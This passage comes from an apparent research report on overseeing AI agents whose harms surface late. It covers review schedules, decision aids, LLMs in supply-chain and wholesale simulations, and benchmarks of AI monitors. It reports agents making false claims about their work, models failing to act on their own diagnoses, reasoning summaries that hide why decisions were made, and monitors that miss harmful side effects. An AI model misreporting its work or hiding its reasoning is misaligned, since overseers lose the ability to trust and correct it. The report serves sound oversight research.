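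An agent's small mistakes could also predict larger ones. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a script in the wrong place, although it had already found the right one. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already read the code containing that step. An overseer who noticed the first mistake might have examined later claims more carefully. A company can test whether small mistakes predict larger ones in its own logs before using small mistakes to trigger checks.

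#### Reviews after the expected delay

When a harm has no good early sign, the overseer can schedule a review for when its consequences should be visible. If accounting errors usually surface at the end of the month, someone can approve the agent's work provisionally and review that same batch again then. The experiments on delayed causes suggest that this would make harms easier to trace, but none tested reviews of an agent's work.

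The review schedule has to allow for flaws that take different lengths of time to appear. If half of the flaws take longer than 30 days, a single review on day 30 will miss at least half of them. Waiting until nearly all are visible leaves the early ones in place for longer, so two reviews may be better than one. If all the damage happens on the day it appears, a later review can help only with recovery and with preventing the next incident.

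These triggers work best together. An overseer might approve irreversible steps in advance, use leading indicators to find common flaws early, and review a sample of older work at fixed intervals to find flaws nobody predicted. No experiment on late harm from agents has compared such a combination with its separate parts, so the case for it rests on the model and on what each kind of check can detect.

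### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and intervene or override the system.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This duty is more directly relevant to late harm because it continues after a system goes into use. The Act sets no standard checking interval for either duty, and neither would usually apply to an agent that only fixes a company's software.

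## Which decision aids help people allow for delay?

Even when a check is well timed, the overseer still has to work out what the results mean. Someone who sees 12 harms in a week has to remember which corrections are already under way and judge whether they will be enough. A decision aid is a display, model, forecast or training course meant to improve this judgment.

Researchers have mostly compared three kinds of help. Outcome feedback tells people the results of their earlier decisions. Cognitive feedback explains how the parts of the system affect one another. Feedforward is advice that people get before they decide, usually as a few simple rules. In the earlier example, where an agent's flaws surfaced after three weeks, the overseer might see these messages:

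| Aid | Message |
|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 12 harms appeared this week. |
| Cognitive feedback | Harms appear three weeks after a flawed change. Each restriction prevents two flawed changes a week. |
| Feedforward | After adding a restriction, wait three weeks before adding another. |

### Managing a simulated software project

Software managers had to deal with harm that appears late long before AI agents existed. Neimeier (1994), in *Dynamics Software Life cycle Model*, cites a book by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick on this problem. Managers generally don't know a project's real progress until it is about 80% complete, when testing shows how many errors it contains.

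Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993), in *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, tested all three aids on people managing simulated software projects. Players decided how many staff to assign and had to balance cost against schedule. According to Hsiao and Richardson, outcome feedback consisted of numerical status reports, feedforward was a set of three formulas to guide decisions, and cognitive feedback was information about how the project worked.

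Players with cognitive feedback did best, but they took longer to decide and looked up more information. Players with feedforward came second. Those with only outcome feedback did poorly and kept changing their staffing decisions. Hsiao and Richardson rank the groups but don't report how much they differed, so readers can use the ranking to choose which aid to try first, but not to estimate how much it would help.

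In the thesis *Feedback in dynamic decision making*, Goodwin (1991) compared the same aids in a software project game and also found that cognitive feedback worked best. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid supervised the thesis, so it adds little independent support.

These players' task was quite similar to overseeing a coding agent, since in both cases errors build up unseen while the work appears to progress. But the players only chose staffing levels and never had to judge whether a particular piece of work was safe.

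### When advice helps

Maxwell's 1995 experiment with a simulated welfare programme produced the opposite ranking. Players who learned decision-making strategies did better than players who learned how the programme's parts affected one another. Hsiao and Richardson suggest that Maxwell's advice may have been more useful because it included rules for different situations and goals. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid's players also had fuller reports of their results, which may have helped them use an explanation.

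In the experiments that Hsiao and Richardson reviewed, specific decision rules improved performance in nearly every test. Explanations of the system helped in some games but not in others. Rules can only be provided if someone already knows a good one, which may not be the case for a new agent.

General advice seems to help less. In *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario*, Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger had students with no military training defend an airfield ten times in a video game. Before each battle, half of them read ten pieces of advice from an army officer with 22 years' experience, such as to deal with attack helicopters immediately. Among the 18 players in the analysis, the advice did not reliably improve predictions or the chance of winning, although advised players won faster in the later battles. Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that the advice was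 too general and that beginners may not have known how to apply it. With nine players in each group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a real benefit.

Useful advice can come from people who have practiced the same task, even if they aren't experts in the field. Stanley and colleagues gave new players transcripts of what experienced players had said while playing the same game, and the comments from the end of their practice helped. For an overseer, the equivalent would be notes from someone who has supervised the same agent for months, provided the agent hasn't changed.

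Planning ahead may matter more than the source of the advice. In *Enhancing the Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, Park, Kim and colleagues (1996) found that the best players of two decision games acted more on predictions than the worst players did. A further experiment, in which the researchers made people act more on predictions, supported the finding.

### Explaining the delay

Telling people that a delay exists seems to do little. Brehmer warned players of a fire-fighting game about delays beforehand, and they did no better. The same was true of people in Heineken's temperature experiment. Berry and Broadbent, and later Wang, explained to players between rounds how their games worked and how the delay affected the results. According to Hsiao and Richardson, players then controlled and understood the system better. The games were different, so the explanation may not be the only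 reason for the different results.

Berry and Broadbent also told some players to search for the pattern between their actions and the results. This helped when actions took effect immediately, but made performance worse when the effects came later. Presumably the players connected the wrong events, like the overseer who credited quick fixes with points that came from the tests. Asking an overseer to work out why something went wrong could backfire in the same way unless the overseer knows roughly how long the harm took to appear.

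### Results with nothing to compare them to

Hsiao, in *Exploration of Outcome Feedback for Dynamic Decision Making*, offers a reason why outcome feedback helps so little. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it rained, so the result is also the correct answer. A beer game player who orders 20 cases finds out what that order led to, but not what a better player would have ordered or how much that player would have saved.

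Hsiao proposed testing a remedy on three groups of beer game retailers. The first group would see only their own results, the second would also see the best competitor's results, and the third would see that competitor's orders as well. A company could similarly show an overseer how the most successful teams restrict the same agent.

But a comparison can mislead people if it covers too short a time. *You don't want to know what you're missing* reports that showing people the rewards they passed up made short-term options look better and made them less likely to choose options that gave larger rewards in the long run. In the earlier example of quick fixes and tests, a display of each week's immediate points would have given the overseer even more reason to drop the tests.

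### Showing everyone the stock

Many beer game players blamed unpredictable customers for their losses. To rule out this explanation, Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told everyone that customers would order between zero and eight cases each week, with every number equally likely, and left this written on a board throughout the game. In theory, players could then keep their stock at the level they wanted by passing on each order unchanged.

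When 11 teams of business students played a supply-chain game, orders varied more at one position than at the position below it in 27 of 33 comparisons. All 44 players also gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. On average, an extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.24 cases, but an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. In a less formal version with logistics managers, many of whom already knew the game, 15 of 16 also gave less weight to beer on order.

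Another 44 students then played while a bar chart showed them the stock or backlog at all four positions every week. The table gives the variance of orders, a measure of how widely they spread around their average.

| Position | Without the chart | With the chart | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

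Because variance squares each deviation, these reductions look larger than the change players would have felt. The typical swing shrank by about 30% for distributors and 21% for factories. Croson and Donohue report p-values of 0.028 for all positions together and 0.043 for distributors and factories, but the evidence is weaker than these values suggest, because their test statistics would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test.

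Even with the chart, 42 of the 44 players neglected the supply line, giving less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. Croson and Donohue think the chart helped distributors and factories by letting them see shortages developing downstream and prepare for the orders that would follow. By analogy, information about harms might be most useful to people far from where the harms appear, such as a central team that sets an agent's permissions for the whole company.

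The chart also showed beer in stock and beer owed but left out beer on order, the most relevant quantity. Adding that number might not be enough, since participants in Sterman's investment experiment had complete information and still neglected what they had on order.

### Tables, graphs and too much information

People might neglect feedback because its format makes it hard to use. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, Atkins, Wood and Rutgers (2002) had people manage an inventory with feedback in either graphs or tables. The graph group performed better, but the table group showed stronger signs of learning. Both groups took about the same time to respond.

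The reasons players gave for their decisions showed that they knew what made the task complex but couldn't cope with it, whichever format they had. So an overseer who can explain that an agent's mistakes surface late may still fail to act on that knowledge.

Two older experiments, by McGeorge and Burton and by Sanderson, also found that graphs improved control. Sanderson also gave people the formula behind the system, which didn't reliably help in abstract form but did when the variables had meaningful names. Most overseers would probably find an equation for latent flaws less useful than a sentence about how flawed changes take weeks to surface.

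More feedback doesn't always improve decisions. In *Feedback design for the control of a dynamic multitasking system* (Neth, Khemlani and Gray, 2008), people managing several tasks performed better with feedback on the system's latest state than with a running score of their overall performance. That result might not hold when effects are delayed, because the latest state then reflects old decisions. *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* describes two studies in which some kinds of support made people's decisions worse. Watching a system and choosing what to do both take attention, so an aid that improves one can interfere with the other.

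Fu and Gonzalez's beer players also benefited at first from a simpler screen, so an overseer's display should probably be sparse.

### Showing effects that are still on their way

A predictive display shows what will happen if nobody does anything more. For a mechanical arm on a delayed video link, it can draw the arm's expected position over the delayed picture as soon as the operator moves the controls. For a large ship, which keeps turning after the crew straightens the rudder, it can draw the expected track ahead. The operator doesn't have to remember effects that are still to come because the display includes them. With such a display, Black's students would have had less reason to stop and wait after each movement.

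A display of pending or predicted effects is the aid that most directly addresses delay neglect, but researchers have paid it little attention in experiments on managing stocks. Hsiao and Richardson's review, which stops in 1997, catalogued 24 factors that researchers had tested in 33 experiments, and none was a display of this kind.

A predictive display also needs a good model of whatever it predicts. A ship's response to its rudder follows known physics and changes little between voyages, but an agent may behave differently after a model update or on a new task. The simulated outcomes that some raters see during training have the same weakness.

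### Trying a policy on a simulator

A simulator lets people make mistakes without causing real harm. It can also play through a year of consequences in an hour, which would give an overseer far more practice than real harms could. Bakken found that players controlled a simulated market better when its cycles were shorter, though the evidence that shorter cycles also helped them learn was marginal.

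Practice improved performance in nearly all the experiments that Hsiao and Richardson reviewed. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid's software projects were one of the few exceptions. But better performance often came without better understanding. Players in Broadbent and Aston's economic simulation made better decisions with practice but could not answer questions about the system any better. In some other experiments, players' answers got worse. Sanderson suspected that these players had not practised enough, and found that understanding improved with longer practice.

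An overseer could use a simulator to test a policy before applying it to a real agent. In the earlier example, a simulation would have shown the overseer that adding a restriction after every bad week leads to overcorrection. But a simulation can mislead if its assumptions are wrong. For example, an overseer who assumed a delay of three weeks when the real one was six would learn the wrong timing.

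Consultants often combine simulators with explanations and advice in the same training course. Hsiao and Richardson point out that this makes it very hard to tell which part helps.

### Teaching people about accumulation

Training could also correct the mistaken belief that a stock follows the pattern of its inflow. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman tested a half-semester course at MIT. Before the test, students had attended eight sessions, two of them on stocks and flows, and completed one assignment on that subject.

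The test was the drawing task from Cronin and colleagues' last experiment, in which students graph the number of people in a store. Sterman compared 167 students who took it late in the course with the 282 who had taken it on the first day of the same course a year earlier. The two groups were different classes, so nobody could do better just by remembering the questions.

| Type of question | Wrong before the course | Wrong after the course |
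|---|---|---|
| Constant difference between flows | 21% | 15% |
| Steadily changing inflow | 46% | 15% |
| Harder, curved patterns | 64% | 41% |
| All questions | 46% | 25% |

The improvement on the easiest questions could be due to chance, but the improvements on the other questions are too large for that. The share of all students who wrongly copied the shape of a flow fell from 33% to 13%.

The classes had similar backgrounds, but students were not randomly assigned to them. About a tenth of the trained group had also attended a workshop on climate change that included stock-flow exercises, which could explain at most ten points of the 21-point fall in errors. A greater concern is that students took the test in the class where they had just learned the answer, a week after an assignment on the same subject. An overseer looking at a list of incidents would get no such hint that accumulation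 mattered.

Sterman doubts that short workshops would be enough, since a quarter of these highly trained students still got the answer wrong after several weeks. How long the improvement lasts is unknown.

### Do the gains carry over?

The evidence that training helps on new tasks is mixed. Sterman describes three experiments by Pala and Vennix with students in system dynamics courses. In one, students improved more on the department store task than a class that had studied research methods did. In another, students did worse on a manufacturing problem after a full semester than before it. In the third, on climate change, they did not improve significantly.

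In a study by Jensen, 15 system dynamics students kept simulated populations of rabbits and foxes in balance about as well as 22 engineering students and 10 first-year students did. This is weak evidence that system dynamics training failed, because the groups were small and differed in many ways, but it fits Strohhecker's finding that scores on accumulation tests are only loosely related to how well people manage a stock.

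Skills may carry over better between tasks that work alike. Hsiao and Richardson report that Bakken's students could apply lessons from a simulated property market to another market game. Hayes and Broadbent found that people who learned a game without delay did better on a similar new game than people who learned it with delay. But when people also had a second task and the rules of both tasks changed, those who had learned with delay did better. Overseers usually have other work and agents change, so training without delay might prepare overseers poorly.

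### Which aids have the best evidence?

This ranking reflects how well the experiments support each aid, not how much it might help an overseer.

| Rank | Aid | Main support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specific decision rules | Helped in nearly every test | Somebody must know a good rule |
| 2 | Practice on a simulator | Helped in nearly every test | May not carry over to other systems |
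| 3 | Explaining how the parts relate | Best aid in the software project game | Mixed results in other games |
| 4 | Graphs | Better control in three experiments | May slow learning |
| 5 | Teaching accumulation | Errors nearly halved in one course | Little sign of better control |
| 6 | Sharing stock levels | Smaller swings at two of four positions | One experiment, borderline statistics |
| 7 | Showing pending effects | Addresses the error directly | Little testing on stocks |

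Outcome feedback alone would rank below all of these. An overseer who sees only a weekly count of incidents has only this kind of feedback.

### A display for an agent's overseer

The aids could be combined in one small display. For the overseer who added too many restrictions in the earlier example, it would show this at the end of week 6:

| Item | Reading |
|---|---|
| Harms this week | 12 (limit: 8) |
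| Pending corrections | 2 restrictions, which should prevent 4 harms a week |
| Expected delay | 3 weeks |
| Estimated latent flaws | 30 |
| Expected harms if nothing changes | Week 7: 12. Week 8: 10. Week 9: 8. |
| Advice | Add nothing before week 9 unless harms exceed the forecast |

An overseer shown only the first row sees 12 harms and adds a third restriction. The forecast shows that the two existing restrictions should be enough. If the list of pending corrections covers every team, it also helps prevent teams from responding separately to the same incident.

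The forecast can also show that a correction isn't working. If 12 harms still appear in week 9, either the restrictions prevent fewer flaws than expected or the flaws take longer to surface. This mismatch gives the overseer a reason to investigate that a weekly count alone would not.

This display is untested. Its design is based on experiments in which people managed beer orders, factories and software projects. People might ignore its forecast, just as participants in the beer experiments ignored beer they had ordered but not yet received. The display would also miss any kind of harm that nobody had thought to count.

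The number of latent flaws is the hardest item to fill in. One way to estimate it is to check a random sample of recent work closely. Suppose the agent made 250 changes in the past three weeks, and an engineer or another AI system checks 50 of them and finds six flaws. That suggests about 30 flaws in all, but with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from 15 to 60. The display should show that range, because an overseer who saw only "30" might trust the forecast too much.

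## Can AI models watch for late consequences on people's behalf?

An AI model could fill in much of the display described above by estimating latent flaws, tracking pending corrections and predicting harms still to come. Whether that would help depends on how well models themselves handle delayed consequences.

### Models in the beer game

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared language models playing the beer game with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Teams of GPT-5 mini copies had costs 33% below the students', and teams of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77% below. Teams of older models had costs about twice the students'.

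Individual runs varied widely around these averages. Over 30 repeats of the same 25-week game, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst run. Judging by the percentages, student teams averaged roughly 6,000 to 7,000, so a company that switched to the model would sometimes have been worse off.

Asking a model for each order 10 or 100 times and using its most common answer did not make the runs more consistent. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a stable ordering policy. The models made systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs or neglecting beer already on order, and repeated questions produced the same errors. A hard limit on spending helped more, cutting GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%.

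In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) told DeepSeek and GPT models how customer demand would vary, as Croson and Donohue had told their students. The models' orders still swung more widely further up the chain, though less erratically than people's. Showing each model the stock at every position made orders steadier in all four setups. But Long and colleagues found that similar information often made the swings worse, so an aid that helps people, or one model, needs to be tested again with another model.

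Newer models seem to neglect the supply line less. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested four current models in a version of the game where goods pass through a port that a typhoon may close. They also tested a simple rule that counts every unit on order, and a rule based on the average habits of Sterman's players.

| Who places the orders | Share of the supply line counted | Cost in normal weather | Change in cost from storm warnings |
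|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 100% | 593 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% or less | 1,051 | +169 |
| Rule based on Sterman's players | 34% | 1,284 | – |

The ranges cover the four positions in the chain. At two of them, Sonnet ordered more when more goods were already on their way. All four models still had lower costs than the rule based on people, but none beat the simple rule.

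The last column matters most for forecasting. A warning on day 11 gave a 50% chance that the port would close, and an update on day 15 raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The best response was a small extra order by the importer, the only company the port supplied directly. Opus, Sonnet and Sol stocked up at every position. They bought roughly two to four times as much extra stock as a rule that covered the expected shortage. The warnings raised average costs for every model, even when the port closed, although the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. By analogy, an automated overseer with a good leading indicator might still tighten its restrictions far too much.

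Joo and colleagues used only ten patterns of demand and set the models to think briefly before answering. The prompt also listed the goods on order every day, which should have made those orders harder to forget. Sterman's players faced a different version of the game, so the comparison with people is rough. *MANGO Arena* (2026) describes a plan to have students and models play a supply-chain game under identical rules.

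There seem to be no published tests of current models on the department store task or similar problems, so we don't know how often models misjudge an accumulating stock they can't see.

### Ninety days at a produce wholesaler

Harm that comes through other people's reactions is harder to trace than a supply chain's costs, which appear on the next statement. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* uses a simulation called SMB Bench to test whether models notice this kind of harm.

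A model runs the buying desk of a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. The business sells 18 to 20 products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with regular orders. Every morning starts a new conversation, so the model remembers only what it wrote in its notebook. It can search the business's records, compare suppliers' prices and place orders. If it switches on "cover" for a customer, the business buys any missing goods at a local market for about two and a half times the wholesale price.

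Each of six businesses runs under three conditions that look identical on the first morning. In normal quarters, customers don't react to short deliveries. In customer-loss quarters, they gradually order less, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce a customer's orders by two-thirds. Supplier-shock quarters add a cheap supplier that becomes unreliable from day 21. When shelves are empty, part of the damage is also missing from the records, which include only what shoppers bought and not what they would have bought.

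Sixteen models played each of the 18 combinations three times, which produced 859 valid runs. The researchers compared the models with a fixed rule that orders enough to cover expected sales until the next delivery, plus a buffer of a day and a half. The rule accounts for goods already on their way and uses no notes.

| Buyer | Normal quarters | Quarters with reacting customers | Average over all tasks |
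|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $907 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | −$8,667 |

On average, only the top three models made more profit than the fixed rule, and none did so in every run. A longer script based on wholesalers' advice, which covered every customer from the first day, made $10,795. Opus 5.5 nearly matched the fixed rule in normal quarters but lost money once customers' delayed reactions began.

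The models' usual mistake was to buy too little, whereas beer game players ordered too much. All nine models that the researchers studied closely bought less produce than the fixed rule did, by 5% to 42%, and runs that bought less earned less.

### From diagnosis to action

Some of these models bought too little even though their own notes showed they needed more. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a sales forecast for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row, planned a modest increase, and then ran out on nine of the next ten days.

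The gap was just as wide for lost customers. In 69 of the 323 quarters with reacting customers (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. It also extended cover to all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of the 323 quarters (3.7%). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but did not act in time in any of them. On day 33 of one run, Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it switched on cover on day 71.

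These percentages make the models look somewhat worse than they were. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, had covered every customer by day 14 of each customer-loss quarter, which left few falling orders to explain. But the other models showed little sign of learning from their losses. Their use of cover grew by similar amounts over the quarter whether or not customers reacted.

In one run, Gemini 4 Argon found the cause of a drop in orders early by comparing two groups of customers. It had covered two customers on day 2 and left four uncovered. By day 10, the uncovered customers' orders had roughly halved while the others' had held steady, so the model covered the remaining four that morning. An overseer could do the same by applying a new restriction to half of an agent's work and comparing the halves later.

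It is unclear why the other models didn't act on their diagnoses. Cover costs money the same morning, while a lost customer costs money weeks later, and the managers in Rahmandad and Gary's simulated firm also favoured quick returns. In one run, Grok 4.7 wrote that "local cover will remain off until demand destruction is observed", a policy that guarantees protection comes too late.

The models' explanations don't settle the question, because most companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. The researchers found 91 decisions for which GPT-6 Astra's or GPT-6.1 Sol's notebook recorded why the model had held back an order. None of the summaries for those decisions included the reason. A person checking an automated monitor through such summaries could easily miss why it hadn't raised an alert.

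The diagnoses were still valuable. The researchers took 50 cases in which a model had noted that it should restock, and replayed the quarter from that morning with the orders the model had described. This raised the value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. A monitor also doesn't have to act on its own findings, because a person or a fixed rule can switch on cover when it reports that short deliveries are driving customers away. The 21.4% is therefore a better guide to its usefulness than the 3.7%, though it is still low for a pattern that was in the records.

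### What training changed

The researchers then tried to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to do better. In earlier attempts with related models, they had rewarded single restocking decisions. The scores for those decisions rose, but profit over the quarter fell because each order also affected delivery fees, spoilage and cash. They had also trained a model to copy the actions of the 44 most profitable runs, but 17 of 24 test runs broke down before the end.

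They had more success with recorded situations. They restored a past run to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the model continue from there four times. Each attempt earned a reward only if it reached day 90 with more profit than the original run. The reward therefore came after many of the consequences, and comparing attempts from the same morning removed the effect of everything that had happened earlier.

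On a business that the model had not seen, the trained and untrained versions each played 12 quarters with the same instructions.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Times it switched cover off again, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training barely changed what the model recognised, but it made the model stick to its decisions. Both versions had instructions to cover every customer from the first day, so the model didn't have to discover that rule. The $1,489 improvement in the average result could easily be due to chance, since its standard error was $1,133. On the business used for development, the two versions were about equally profitable.

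Keeping its promises to customers also exposed the trained model's poor stock planning. It held less than a day's stock on average, although deliveries took longer than that, and it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending went on goods it could have bought earlier from an ordinary supplier on credit. Training had started no earlier than day 60, so the model had never practised the stocking decisions of the early weeks.

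### Judging a finished run

A monitor could also look for problems after an agent finishes. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as judges of long computer tasks, such as designing a logo in one program and editing it in another. People recorded 166 hours of these tasks, with a median of 121 steps per task.

The recordings came in pairs with slightly different instructions. The researchers swapped the instructions within pairs to get recordings that looked complete but showed the wrong task. In one, the person drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it correctly, but the swapped instruction asked for a triangle. The benchmark has 523 successful runs and 850 failures.

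Lù and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes they accepted and the share of failures they rejected. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.5 was the best judge on the 528 hardest runs, scoring 80.9%. It rejected 90% of the failures but also 28% of the successes. On the easier runs, it scored 92.6%.

GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the whole run at once, and much higher when it could open screenshots and search the record. The same change lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's score from 77.6% to 70.4%. A company therefore can't assume that a monitor with more tools will be more accurate.

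The judges were worst at naming harmful side effects, where the person had achieved the goal but also done something costly or risky that nobody had asked for. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 24% of these runs, and no other judge got above 12%. By comparison, GPT-5.5 identified 78% of the runs that missed the main goal. A judge had to reject the run and choose the right label, so some of the misses were runs that it rejected for a different reason. But Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run in which the person posted an update to a company's all-staff channel without being asked.

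These side effects were visible in the recording, but latent flaws often are not, so judges would probably have even more trouble detecting late harm, though Lù and colleagues did not test this. All the recordings were of people, and agents may fail in other ways. The judges were models from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

### Picking out decisions for a person to check

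A monitor can point a person to the few decisions that matter instead of judging the whole run. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test this on software projects. One part, SilentSwap, uses the 500 changes described earlier, which the programs' existing tests did not catch.

Another part, SpecGAP, uses 100 projects with 484 requirements deleted from their instructions. The monitor has to notice where the finished program depends on a choice the instructions no longer specify, such as how to score an unanswered question.

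FeedbackTrace comes closest to testing for late harm. It uses 100 real coding sessions, most of them chosen because the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection, and has to describe the decision the user should check and find the evidence for it. In one example, an agent's cleanup step risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

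Eight models tried all three parts, working either from the original files and logs or with the help of a graph. A program builds the graph by linking each action to the request behind it and the result that followed. The table shows the best score any model reached, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Part | What the monitor must identify | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Choices the instructions don't settle | 0.49 | 0.56 |
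| SilentSwap | How the program's behaviour has changed | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Decisions that users later questioned | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The graph helped weaker monitors more on FeedbackTrace, raising Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.38 to 0.48. Two other AI models graded these answers, so the scores depend partly on their judgment. Sun and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so an experienced developer might score higher or lower than 0.52.

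FeedbackTrace also contains only problems that a user noticed during the session. A monitor could do well on it and still miss flaws that surface a month later.

### Why use models at all?

Given these scores, the case for automated monitors depends partly on how poorly people do the same job. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, an automated checker blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid software testers did. Models are also cheap, with GPT-5.5 judging each of Lù and colleagues' recordings for about 40 cents. The first human review of a recording took 1.7 hours on average, but the reviewers were also checking the recording's quality.

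Long tasks affect models too, though not by tiring them. Sun and colleagues divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into three groups by length. Working from the original logs, three of the monitors found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. With the graph, the figure for the longest sessions rose to 53%. In the wholesale simulation, Gemini 4 Argon often tried to save notes that were over the size limit and did not always try again. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days in a row without saving anything.

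A stronger reason to use models is that they can run replays and simulations. As in the wholesale study, a model can try many actions from the same restored morning, which would take a person far too long. Models can also play the people affected by a decision, as in RLHS, although a simulated customer may not react as a real one would.

### Shared blind spots

A second monitor can make up for the first one's mistakes only if it catches flaws the first one misses. Suppose an agent leaves 100 latent flaws and each monitor misses 30% of them. If the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, the second misses about nine of the 30 flaws that got past the first. If both miss the same flaws, all 30 get through.

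This can happen with a single model, as when Long and colleagues repeated their questions and found that 100 answers were no more reliable than one. Using different models may not be enough either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which more capable models were more alike in failing to correct errors. Their agreement improved prices when the information they shared was accurate, but did harm when it was false. It is unclear whether this happens in other fields. For oversight, the danger would be greatest when the agent and its monitor are the same model, because the monitor may accept the same flaws the agent did.

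A company can measure how often two monitors miss the same flaws by planting flaws and counting how many get past both. A second monitor that finds fewer flaws overall may be the better addition if it finds ones the first misses. Fixed rules and human reviewers could also catch flaws that models miss, since neither relies on a model to notice them.

### Forecasts that take months to check

Whether a person or an AI monitor predicts late harm, nobody knows if the prediction was right until the harm has had time to appear.

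Suppose a monitor estimates that each of 100 changes has a 10% chance of causing harm within three months. If the estimate is right, about ten changes will cause harm, but by chance alone the number could be from about four to 16. The number would usually fall within that range even if the true chance were 15%. A company would therefore need several hundred forecasts to measure the monitor's accuracy well, and would have to wait three months for the results. By then, it may have replaced the monitor, the agent or both.

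A company can test a monitor more quickly on old records. It can take runs that finished months ago, hide what happened afterwards and have the monitor predict it, much as FeedbackTrace hides the user's objection. This could give hundreds of results in a day. But the records contain only harms that somebody eventually found and traced to the agent, and a monitor may do well on these while missing other kinds. To find the harms it misses, the company would also have to examine a random sample of old changes that the monitor passed as safe.
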